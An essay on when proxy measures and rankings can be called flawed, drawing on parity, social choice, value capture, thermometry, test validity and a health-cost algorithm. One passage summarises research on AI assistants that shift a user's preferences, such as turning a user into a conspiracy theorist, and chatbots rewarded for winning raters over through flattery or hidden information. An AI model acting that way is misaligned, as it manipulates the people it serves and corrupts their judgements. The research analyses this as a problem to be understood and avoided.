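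The same happens in the school if D+, a slightly improved version of D, scores 81 for literacy and 50 for curiosity. If literacy's weight were exactly 0.6, B and D would tie at 68 and D+ would win with 68.6. But if any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable, D+ is anywhere from 2 points behind B to 3.2 ahead, so the governors still can't decide between them.

Philosophers explain such cases in different ways. Perhaps one option is better, or they are equal, and we don't know which. Perhaps the options are incomparable. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, and these may be borderline cases. Chang proposes that the options are comparable and *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues against the appeal to ignorance with the example of someone who finds that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better than the other, and that a slightly more fragrant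 tea would not taste better than the coffee. This person knows how both drinks taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

Chang's argument that the options are comparable can be adapted to the school. If we lower D's literacy one point at a time until it reaches 70, the result is clearly worse than B, and so comparable with it. She holds that such a small change in one respect can't turn comparable options into incomparable ones. So if we go back up one point at a time, we should conclude that D is also comparable with B.

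I find this the weaker half of her case.

"Worse than B" must stop being true at some one-point step on the way up, so comparability might stop at some step too. Chang expects some readers to suspect that her arguments rely on vague words, but she denies that the cases are borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists published objections on both sides.

These explanations imply different verdicts on the test, which ranks D above B. If the governors just don't know which programme is better, the ranking may be correct. If "better" is vague, the claim that D is better than B may be neither true nor false. If the programmes are incomparable or on a par, the claim is false.

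### Ranking them anyway

A test that gives each programme one number can't leave B and D unranked, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal. Equal scores don't help, because if D+ scores higher than D, it must also score higher than B. So a single number can't reflect the small improvement without ranking a pair that ought to stay unranked. Wang argues more generally that combining several objectives into one total presupposes a complete ranking.

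Giving each programme a range of totals doesn't help much. At weights from 0.5 to 0.7, D's total runs from 65 to 71 and D+'s from 65.5 to 71.7. The ranges overlap, although D+ is better at every weight. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity.

Chang thinks that ranking such options is a flaw. In a talk at Oxford in February 2025, she argued that people can respond to a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. The governors, for example, might commit themselves to making the school a place for curious children. If they only read that D scored 80 and B scored 75, they may never notice that they had this choice.

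*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people whose preferences train AI systems generally have to choose between two answers and can't call them incomparable. It concludes that the procedure is "flawed from the start". Wang explains that the recorded choice is the same whether someone who picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona prefers Lisbon, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference only after deliberating. Wang doubts that an extra "incommensurable" button would help much, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

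Sen's advice to the ass supports the opposite answer. If B and D are both maximal, a school that follows the test and picks D has done nothing wrong. Wang thinks it matters that machines can't identify hard choices, but denies that this difference from people is a fault in itself. We have long let ordinary software choose for us without expecting it to detect hard choices, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous.

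A complete ranking can even prevent mistakes. Suppose the governors haven't ruled out any weights and treat every unranked pair as a free choice. They might replace B with D one year and D with A the next. Neither change is clearly for the worse, but the school ends up with less literacy and less curiosity than it had under B. A school that always follows the same weighted sum can't make both changes, even if it picked the weights arbitrarily, because B's total is higher than A's whatever the weights.

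Whether the ranking is a flaw therefore depends on how the school uses it. Using it to choose between these two programmes does no harm, but reporting that D is better is false if the two are on a par. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, defines options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On his account, the governors may prefer D, in line with the test's ranking, but it is a mistake to treat that preference as rationally required.

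### Groups that have no ranking

Wang suggests building a machine that uses several sets of weights and acts only when the same option comes out best under all of them. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. In a real group, the disagreement is between people, and even a majority vote may not produce a ranking.

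Suppose the school adds a programme E, and the parents also care about kindness.

| Programme | Literacy | Curiosity | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 75 | 45 | 80 |

Three parents vote. One cares only about literacy and ranks the programmes D, E, B. One cares only about curiosity and ranks them B, D, E. One cares only about kindness and ranks them E, B, D. Two of the three parents therefore prefer B to D, two prefer D to E, and two prefer E to B. This cycle is known as *Condorcet's paradox*, and it means that majority preference gives no ranking of these three programmes.

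The paradox couldn't arise if the parents only weighed literacy against curiosity. If an odd number of parents each gave literacy a different weight relative to curiosity, the parent with the middle weight would be on the winning side of every vote, so the majority's ranking would match hers.

Arrow's theorem shows that other voting rules don't remove the difficulty. According to a review of Sen's work in The New York Review of Books, Kenneth Arrow proved that there is no way to combine everyone's preferences into a choice for society as a whole. More exactly, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing each pair only by how people rank that pair, and not letting one person decide everything.

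But all three parents rank C last, and the test ranks it first, so they can agree that the test has failed even though, as a group, they have no ranking of B, D and E. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that when preferences conflict, no single reward function can align with every group. This is true of the parents' preferences among their top three programmes, but it doesn't justify a reward function that favours C.

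A majority is not enough for the same kind of verdict. Two of the three parents think the test was wrong to put D above B. But every order of B, D and E goes against at least one majority preference, so if that were enough to make a measure flawed, every measure that ranked these programmes would be flawed.

One dissenter can undo a verdict that rests on unanimity. If a fourth parent sells programme C and ranks it first, the group no longer agrees. Sen's approach offers a reply, because he gives weight to rankings that people can reasonably defend after hearing other people's reasons. The other parents don't have to accept the seller's commission as a reason. But this reply requires judging which reasons are good, which can't be done by counting votes.

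### A programme that no weighting favours

Someone who holds the ranking view can therefore give up the claim that every outcome has a place in one true order and still condemn the choice of C, because that verdict requires only the judgement that A is better. People who deny that there is a single true ranking can make the same judgement, since A ranks above C on every reasonable account of what the governors value. But they still have to make some value judgements, because someone who saw nothing good in literacy or curiosity would have no reason to prefer A.

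The two views can still disagree about particular choices. If only literacy and curiosity count, as before, and a programme F scores 74 on literacy and 56 on curiosity, neither B nor D beats it on both. But B has a higher total than F when literacy's weight is 0.6 or less, and D does when it is 0.6 or more. F always trails the leader by at least 1.2 points. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes this as a general limit of weighted sums, which can miss options that nothing else beats on every criterion.

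If one weighting is the true one, choosing F is a mistake, even if nobody ever finds out whether B or D was the right choice. If there is no true weighting, only several reasonable ones, some below 0.5 and some above 0.7, then no single programme beats F on all of them, so F is maximal in Sen's sense. A critic could still object that on each reasonable weighting, some programme beats F, but would have to explain why this matters when it isn't the same programme each time.

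The true ranking need not be a weighted sum. A school that required at least 72 for literacy and 55 for curiosity would choose F, because no other programme meets both conditions.

A district with ten schools may be able to choose programmes without deciding whether there is a true weighting. If it uses B in six schools and D in four, the averages are 74 for literacy and 59 for curiosity, so the mix matches F on literacy and beats it on curiosity. This helps only if the district cares about averages. A parent choosing a programme for one child can't combine B and D in this way.

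## Whether the standard must be independent of the measure

The governors of the school could have ranked all their programmes without further work by defining the better of any two as the one with the higher test score. C would have come first, and the test could not have ranked any pair wrongly. A ranking can also come to match a measure gradually. If the governors looked at little besides test scores for ten years, they might stop caring about much else, and they would then rank C first too.

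If the governors adopt the declaration, the measure defines the standard and so cannot be wrong. If instead their values drift because they use the measure, it can still be wrong, because what they care about is still distinct from the score and the two could diverge again. But the agreement between their values and the score is no evidence that the test is any good, since using the test is what produced that agreement.

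### Cakes, trials and bets

The political philosopher John Rawls drew a distinction that helps separate measures that can be wrong from those that cannot. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he compared three procedures to work out what makes a distribution of goods fair.

Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece after the others have chosen. He expects to be left with the smallest slice if they are unequal, so he makes them equal. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice*. People can say what a fair division is before anyone cuts the cake, and the procedure is sure to produce it, as long as the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get.

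A criminal trial is a case of *imperfect procedural justice*. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. Whether he did so doesn't depend on the trial. No workable rules of evidence lead to the right result every time, so even a careful and honest court may convict an innocent man.

Gambling illustrates *pure procedural justice*. If people make a series of fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. Fair bets could have produced any division of the original stakes, so nobody can tell from the final amounts alone whether they are fair. Rawls adds that the players must actually have made the bets, since otherwise almost any distribution would count as fair.

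We can ask whether cutting the cake or holding the trial produced the wrong result. A kitchen scale will show if a clumsy cutter left unequal slices, and new evidence may show that the court jailed the wrong man. If the players kept to the rules, the result of the bets can't be wrong, because there is no separate standard to check it against.

Most proxies resemble the trial because what they stand in for exists independently of the measure. Hanoi, for example, had some number of live rats whether or not anyone counted tails. Fernández-Dols's example of checkmate resembles the bets because the rules create the goal.

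The contractors in Texarkana who taught the answers to the final test treated the score as settling what they were owed, while their critics treated it as evidence of whether the children could read. A contract can define what a school district owes for a given score, but it can't define whether a child can read an unfamiliar page. People already wanted to know that, and if a contract redefined "reading", they would ask the same question in other words.

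### Criticising a measure that defines its target

A measure that defines its target is still open to criticism, because someone may misapply it. If a chess player announces checkmate but has overlooked the king's escape, the player has not won, and an arbiter who records a win has made a mistake under the rules.

The rules may also be unfair. Rawls's bets lead to fair results only because the players join freely and each bet has an expected gain of zero. Roulette fails the second condition, even if the players join freely, because the house has an edge. Betting does not itself create these conditions, so even the pure case needs an independent standard for the procedure, though not for the result. Rawls also sets a loose limit on results, since he would count a well-designed society's outcome as just whatever it is, "at least so long as it is within a certain range".

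Or the practice may not be worth having in its present form. Some chess players have argued that stalemate, which is a draw, should be a win for the side that leaves its opponent without a legal move. They have to argue that the change would make chess a better game, perhaps because fewer games would be drawn, since they can't say that the present rule picks the wrong result. A parent who thinks her son spends too many hours at the board has a different complaint, but she too is appealing to something that chess doesn't define.

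If a ministry defines a good education as a test score of at least 60, the score cannot be a flawed measure of a good education, just as checkmate cannot be a flawed measure of winning at chess. But parents can then accept that the local school provides a good education in the ministry's sense and still ask why they should want one. If the ministry answers that high scorers reason better or find work more easily, it has named a target separate from the score, and the score can turn out to be a poor guide to it.

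### Step counts and law school rankings

Most people put a game's goals aside when the game ends. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that metrics offer some of the pleasures of a game, a clear goal and an exact score, in parts of life that have no such end. *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) describes a long European holiday that a relative of Nguyen's took with two old friends, who both wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

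He calls this *value capture*. A person or group begins with values that are rich and subtle, or still forming, and enters a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of them. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which he says that "the simplified version takes over."

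People can rely on a metric without being captured by it. Someone may aim for a daily step count, consider after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. A student who hopes to work for immigration reform may consult law school rankings because a well-known school would give her influence. She isn't captured if she weighs that influence against what each school would teach her.

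Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. Before it appeared, schools had different missions. Some trained corporate lawyers and others served local communities, so applicants had to work out what they wanted. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whose study he draws on, the rankings soon dominated most applicants' choices, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions. In Nguyen's account, an administrator whose school fell in the rankings would lose donations and applicants, so she had to pursue a higher place even if she thought the formula was a bad measure of a law school. Most applicants, however, seemed to care directly about getting into the "best" school, by which they meant the highest in the ranking, so they no longer had a separate view of what made a school good that they could use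 to criticise the ranking.

Capture doesn't seem to require money. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report warning that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, although rising brought no concrete rewards. This is weaker evidence than the law school case, since a government may want a high rank for its reputation without believing that the index measures quality of life.

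The change can also be partial. An academic may still say that she values truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by its citations. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. It is easier to criticise than a complete change because she still holds, at least in words, a standard that her articles could fail to meet however many citations they receive.

### Managers who take the measure for the thing measured

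In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use accounting experiments to study a related effect they call *surrogation*, which they define as acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction comes to treat the customer survey score as satisfaction itself. The researchers' explanation is that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing, as when the manager answers "What was the score?" instead of "Are our customers satisfied?"

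They predicted that surrogation would be most common when managers' pay depends on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less common when it depends on several measures of the same aim. Two experiments supported both predictions. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and also when they changed it so that maximising the measure came at a cost, which suggests that managers were not simply trying to increase their pay.

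In a later paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same three researchers found that managers who had helped to select a strategy were less prone to surrogation. Merely deliberating about the strategy did not seem to have this effect. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that having a measure was enough to cause surrogation even if no pay depended on it. It also supports the idea that keeping the measure and the aim separate takes more effort than merging them.

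These results make it more credible that a measure can displace an aim without anyone deciding that it should, which is one part of Nguyen's account. They are weaker evidence that people's values change. A surrogating manager mistakes the score for the thing it is meant to measure. If a colleague pointed out that the angriest customers never fill in the survey, she might well agree that the score had misled her. A manager whose values had changed could accept the same fact and not care. Both would choose the option with the higher score, so their choices alone may not show whether their values have changed.

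Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, claims that proxies can shape abstract goals as well as displace them, through their "legibility", roughly how easy they are to read. Beliefs about how one is doing can be rewarding entirely within the imagination, so a proxy may catch on without predicting anything in the outside world. Ainslie compares such proxies to paper currencies, which keep their value only while something protects them from inflation. A proxy is protected by being legible and by standing out among its rivals, and one that makes a good story may become a goal in its own right. One of his examples is the belief that eating or avoiding a certain food is morally good.

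If Ainslie is right, people may sometimes have no fully formed goal before they encounter the proxy. A man who wants to "get healthy" may have nothing more definite in mind until he sees the 10,000-step target on his step counter. Ainslie's commentary is short and rests on a general theory of reward, so it doesn't show much about how often this happens. But Nguyen's definition also allows for it, since it covers people whose values are still forming.

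### Judging people who have come to value the metric

Suppose that John and Shelley now rank their evenings by step count and would happily plan the same holiday again. If a proxy fails only by departing from what its users want, the step count used to be a poor measure of a good evening and has become an excellent one by changing what John and Shelley want. They may not feel any unease that a critic could appeal to, because Nguyen accepts that captured people can be energetic and wholehearted. He compares them to a capitalist who is fully committed to money.

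*Their earlier values.* Before they bought the counters, John and Shelley presumably preferred an evening at the opera with an old friend to one spent walking up and down. The counter is a bad guide by that ranking, which probably explains much of readers' dismay at the story. But earlier values are not always better. Nguyen avoided most exercise for about twenty years because he thought of it as burning calories on a treadmill. Then he discovered rock climbing. At first he tried to climb ever harder routes and was miserable. Now he looks for elegant routes and tries to climb them delicately. His younger self might well have thought this a waste of time, but it would be odd to judge his climbing by that younger self's values. Earlier values are also no help in Ainslie's kind of case, where there was no definite goal until the metric supplied one.

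If the standard is *their later values*, the counter is not flawed, but neither is any other metric that wins its users over. A ministry could then improve a bad test by advertising it. Users' later values do not always favour the metric, however. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for the sake of health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about the larger goal. The verdict then depends on how much later one asks. By Ainslie's test of whether a preference lasts, a metric would be flawed if it captured someone for a year but not if it captured her for life.

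The standard could be what John and Shelley would endorse on reflection. They might change their minds if they knew everything they had lost by relying on the counters and thought it over calmly. But people reflect with the values they already have. If John and Shelley judge the holiday by their steps, learning more about it will only convince them that they should have walked more. To rule out that result, we would have to specify which values they should start from, which is what reflection was supposed to settle.

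Reflection works better when the capture is incomplete. Under Nguyen's definition, the metric needs to dominate only some part of life, so John and Shelley may still care about their friends and their knees when they are not thinking about exercise. Because the counter didn't create those concerns, John and Shelley can use them to judge it flawed. An independent standard therefore has to lie outside the measure's influence, but it can still belong to the people who use the measure.

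Nguyen locates the harm in people's flourishing, a good that does not depend on their attitudes. He is undecided about the more obvious complaint, that capture violates their autonomy, because people often buy a Fitbit in order to be motivated by it. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people improve their goals. They try one out, learn from their interest, boredom or dread how well it fits their personality and circumstances, and then adjust it, as Nguyen did with climbing. An institution's metric is hard to adjust in this way, because it is useful only if everybody counts in the same way. An admissions officer could not sort applicants by average grade if each applicant had a private definition of a good grade. A value that someone adopts from such a metric is therefore likely to fit her badly, whether or not she chose it freely. Nguyen still thinks that a shared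 and inflexible target may be worthwhile despite this drawback for vaccination rates or carbon emissions, but is much less likely to be worthwhile for fitness or family life.

For readers who find "flourishing" mysterious, Nguyen offers a plainer version, in which values that people have adjusted to their own experience are better suited to an engaged and emotionally positive life. This changes the claim more than it seems to. Someone who cheerfully counts steps and enjoys every walk may already have such a life, so the plainer version gives little reason to call the step count flawed. To call it flawed, someone has to say that friendship and opera belong to a good life even for a person who no longer wants them. Many people believe this about friendship, but it is a claim about what is really better, and opponents of the ranking view find that part of the view hardest to accept.

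Richardson (2024), in *Value Magnetism*, defends a similar claim about concepts. Richardson argues that the common view, on which our goals and interests determine which concepts we ought to use, can't make sense of disputes about concepts that are resolved by factors partly independent of our values. If the dispute over what counts as fitness is resolved this way, a town that came to use "fitness" to mean "many steps" could be making a mistake even if nobody there minded. A defender of the common view can answer that no dispute is resolved this way.

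The relative who went on the holiday can complain without any of this. She wore no counter, her values hadn't changed, and by her own standard the step counts spoilt the trip. But her complaint is about how the counters affected her, and it doesn't settle whether John and Shelley were worse off.

### An assistant that can change its user

The choice between these standards matters in practice when a machine optimises one of them and can also influence the person it serves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the usual model of a learning agent to this case by adding a variable θ (theta) for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ, so the same person may later give the same action a different score.

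In their simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If the assistant shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them. If the assistant stops, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the first showing −100 and each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, two showings total zero and three total +100.

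Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such an assistant might have. Five of them correspond roughly to standards already discussed.

| Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step |
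| Bob's in whichever state the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
| Bob's in every state he could reach | Nothing |

An assistant that relies on the user's initial judgement can still have a reason to influence him, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, and if he did become a poet he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores every step at −10. It changes his values in order to satisfy the old ones. The same can happen if the assistant relies instead on the judgement the user would have in a state of mind that the designer has picked as correct, such as being free of bias.

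The design of existing systems already roughly reflects choices of this kind. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time counts the user's judgement at each moment. Chatbots are usually trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to counting judgement at the end. This training therefore rewards a chatbot for winning its raters over, even by flattery or by hiding information.

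Under the cautious rule in the last row of the table, the assistant may adopt a policy only if the user would judge it at least as good as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. If several policies pass, the assistant picks one that no other passing policy improves on in some states without being worse in others. This needs only a partial ranking. For John, the rule would exclude cancelling dinner to walk, which his earlier self opposes, and skipping a walk for dinner, which his present self opposes. It could allow the assistant to suggest that everyone walk to the restaurant.

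Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings only inaction satisfies the rule. The rule also lets a single objection block an action, even if the objection comes from a state of mind that would exist only if the assistant brought it about. A harmless improvement can therefore be ruled out because Bob would object to it if he were a fanatic, even though he will never become one. If a metric has already captured the user when the assistant arrives, inaction may well leave him captured.

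They also point out that different stories can produce the same scores. A friend once taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in live jazz. Someone who went from loathing jazz to loving it could have exactly Bob's scores, −100 at first and +100 afterwards, yet most people would thank the friend and object to the conspiracy theories. So we can't tell from the scores which judgement should count.

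For Nguyen, the difference is partly that he went on to develop a taste in jazz that wasn't a copy of his friend's. One could build a standard on this, modeled on Rawls's bets, by which a person's values are in order, whatever they are, provided that she reached them by a good process. Philosophers still disagree about which processes qualify. But Nguyen himself thinks that people should adjust their values to their own experience because this tends to produce values under which they flourish. That makes the process more like a trial than a bet, since a person could adjust her values with great care and still end up with ones that are bad for her, just as an honest court can convict an innocent man.

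## Whether faults can be found before the standard is stated

Nguyen's relative knew that the step counts had spoilt her holiday, though she might have struggled to say what makes a holiday good. Many complaints about measures are like hers. Parents say that a reading test is no good but can't say what they would use instead. The school may reply that they can't call the test flawed until they can say what a sound one would measure. Physicists once had a similar problem with thermometers, but they found reasons to reject some without knowing the true temperature of anything.

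### Thermometers that disagreed

Thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into equal parts. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave the same reading at both marks but different readings in between. For example, when a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26, according to NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a history by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang.

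Checking which liquid expands evenly as it warms requires a thermometer that one already trusts. Hasok Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*. To infer temperature from the volume of a liquid, one needs the law that connects them, but to establish that law, one needs to measure temperature. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury came closest to the calculated values. But the calculation assumes that the same amount of heat warms water equally at every temperature, and checking that also requires a trusted thermometer.

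One response is to say that each type of thermometer defines its own kind of temperature. Then no thermometer can be wrong, just as no test could be wrong once the school governors defined the best programme by its test score. Another is to choose one type by convention, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. But if temperature is a real property of the bath, at most one type of thermometer measures it correctly.

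In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault asked an easier question, whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), which follows Hasok Chang's account, reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers, which use trapped air in place of a liquid, stayed within about 0.3°C of one another even when Regnault varied the density of the air, so he preferred them.

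His argument assumes only that a bath has one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 300 and 305 degrees, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without knowing which.

A conventionalist could have defined temperature as the reading of a mercury thermometer made with one particular type of glass. Regnault's comparison counts against this definition only if the glass is just a container whose composition shouldn't affect the reading. Agreement among air thermometers is also weak evidence that they are accurate, since they could all be wrong in the same direction. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter, Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature, and his comparisons went up to only about 340°C.

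The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured higher temperatures, such as those in kilns, by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics thought his figures far too high and saw no reason to believe that clay shrinks evenly. In Hasok Chang's view, each of the critics' own methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement was stronger evidence because the methods worked in different ways. One critic might time how long a hot object took to cool and another might use the expansion of air, and these methods are less likely to share an error than two air thermometers are.

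### Correcting the starting point

In an episode of The HPS Podcast, Hasok Chang describes a process he calls *epistemic iteration*, in which people begin an inquiry from an imperfect position and use its results to correct that position. People first trusted thermometers because they rose in water that felt hot and fell in water that felt cold. Later, people used thermometers to correct their sense of touch. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in iced water, then puts both in tepid water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The thermometer gives one reading, and most people conclude that their sense of touch was wrong. Chang compares this to a man who can't see the smudges on his glasses when he holds them, but can see them when he puts the glasses on and looks in a mirror.

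Air thermometers gained support in the same way. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the theory of heat engines, without referring to any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits experiments by Thomson and James Joule with establishing that Regnault's instruments agreed in practice with the new scale. Those experiments relied on ordinary thermometers.

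Someone who believes in a true standard can say that these corrections worked because they brought the instruments closer to real temperatures. Hasok Chang prefers to judge progress by aims that people already had, such as consistency and precision. The history fits both accounts, and on either one Regnault had good reason to reject mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass before Thomson's scale confirmed his choice. The history also makes the regress of proxies less alarming, since people can use each imperfect standard to find faults in the one before it.

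### Unreliable tests

Psychologists call a test *reliable* if it gives consistent results. If a child scores 40 on a reading test on Monday and 70 on Tuesday, something is probably wrong, because a child's reading ability doesn't change that much in a day.

Unreliability limits how good a test can be at measuring anything. Write a score as X = T + E, where T is the average a person would get over many sittings and E is a chance error. The reliability ρ (rho) is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the errors on two days are independent and equally variable, ρ is also the correlation between the two sets of scores. For any target Y that is unrelated to the errors,

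corr(X, Y) = √ρ × corr(T, Y),

and this cannot exceed √ρ. If the scores from Monday and Tuesday correlate at 0.49, the test cannot correlate above 0.7 with reading ability, or with intelligence, or with anything else unrelated to the errors. A school can know this before it has decided what the test is for.

If a test gives different results on different days, a school can count that as a fault only if it knows that what it wants to measure hasn't changed. A mood questionnaire that gives different results on Monday and Tuesday may be working perfectly, because moods change. A reliable test can also be bad, like a scale that always reads ten grams heavy.

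### Causes and consequences

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. On this account, validity does not depend on anyone's evidence, so a test can be invalid before anyone can explain why. It also does not depend on values. When the contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to the final test, coaching rather than reading ability began to cause the differences between children's scores, and that is true whether or not reading is worth learning.

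This definition makes the verdict depend on whether the attribute exists. If "good education" is a loose name for many different things, no test measures it, and the definition doesn't help a ministry choose between two tests. The definition is also lenient. A scale that reads ten grams too high passes because more flour still produces a higher reading.

Borsboom and colleagues were arguing against a view that many psychologists share, best known from the work of Samuel Messick. Messick held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, so judging it includes looking at the consequences of use. He counted a bad consequence against a test only if it came from a fault in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the attribute or picking up something irrelevant. For example, if good mechanics fail a test of mechanical skill because the instructions are long and hard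 to read, the resulting shortage of mechanics is a sign that the test partly measures reading.

Someone who holds the causal account can fault that test too. The two accounts differ when people put an accurate test to a bad use. If a school expels every child with a low score on an accurate reading test, Borsboom and colleagues can say that the test is valid and the expulsions are wrong. For Messick, judging validity includes judging whether the scores are a proper basis for expelling children, which nobody can do without a view of what schools are for. The disagreement is partly about the word "validity", but it also affects where people look for faults. The consequences of using a measure are often the first sign that it is measuring the wrong thing.

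### Measuring well-being

*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) examines how psychologists validate questionnaires about well-being. They start with some idea of what they want to measure, check that answers to different questions correlate with one another, and then check that total scores correlate with other things as expected. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five questions, passed such checks in 1985. One underlying factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active and keen on learning they were. The same study found correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 with two single-question measures of well-being, according to Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale*.

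Alexandrova and Haybron think this method is defensible in theory, and compare it to Hasok Chang's account of temperature, in which scientists use a concept and its instruments to correct each other. They object that psychologists in practice rely on the statistics and avoid asking what well-being is. Almost everything correlates with well-being to some extent, so two measures can both pass the statistical tests while giving different results about what matters most. In one global survey, people's overall evaluations of their lives followed material prosperity more closely, while their reported feelings were more closely related to being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning something new. Some researchers preferred the evaluations because these responded more to income and good government. But the correlations can't show which measure is better. If well-being consists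 of feeling good, as hedonists believe, feelings may respond less to income and government because these matter less to well-being than people think.

Another of Alexandrova and Haybron's examples is the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, which asks people whether they feel "alert", "attentive", "proud" and so on. Its designers took a long list of English mood words and removed those that added little statistically. Alexandrova and Haybron say the remaining 20 leave out joy, sadness, tranquillity and stress. They propose that researchers also check a measure's *normative validity*, meaning whether it reflects what is important about the thing it measures.

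They criticise the scale without saying what well-being is. One of them has a theory of happiness, but the criticism does not rely on it, since on almost any theory joy matters more than alertness. They allow that the scale may be a reasonable measure, and show only that the statistics don't justify confidence in it. This is easier to show than that the measure is wrong, and it requires much less agreement about well-being.

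### Health costs and health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one proxy with another. American health systems use software to select patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The software in the study predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year and does not use race as an input. The hospital that supplied the data automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile.

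The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The researchers then counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several causes for the lower spending, including difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust and discrimination.

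The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. In the highest-risk group, 14.1 per cent of patients were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell by 84 per cent.

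The standard here was a second measure, also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnoses probably understates the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia, and found Black patients less healthy on all of them at the same score. They found the fault without a single, precise measure of health, which they say does not exist.

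Comparing cost with the count of illnesses reveals a flaw only given the software's stated goal of finding patients with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money.

### Programming tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real repair to open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and its repair must pass hidden tests.

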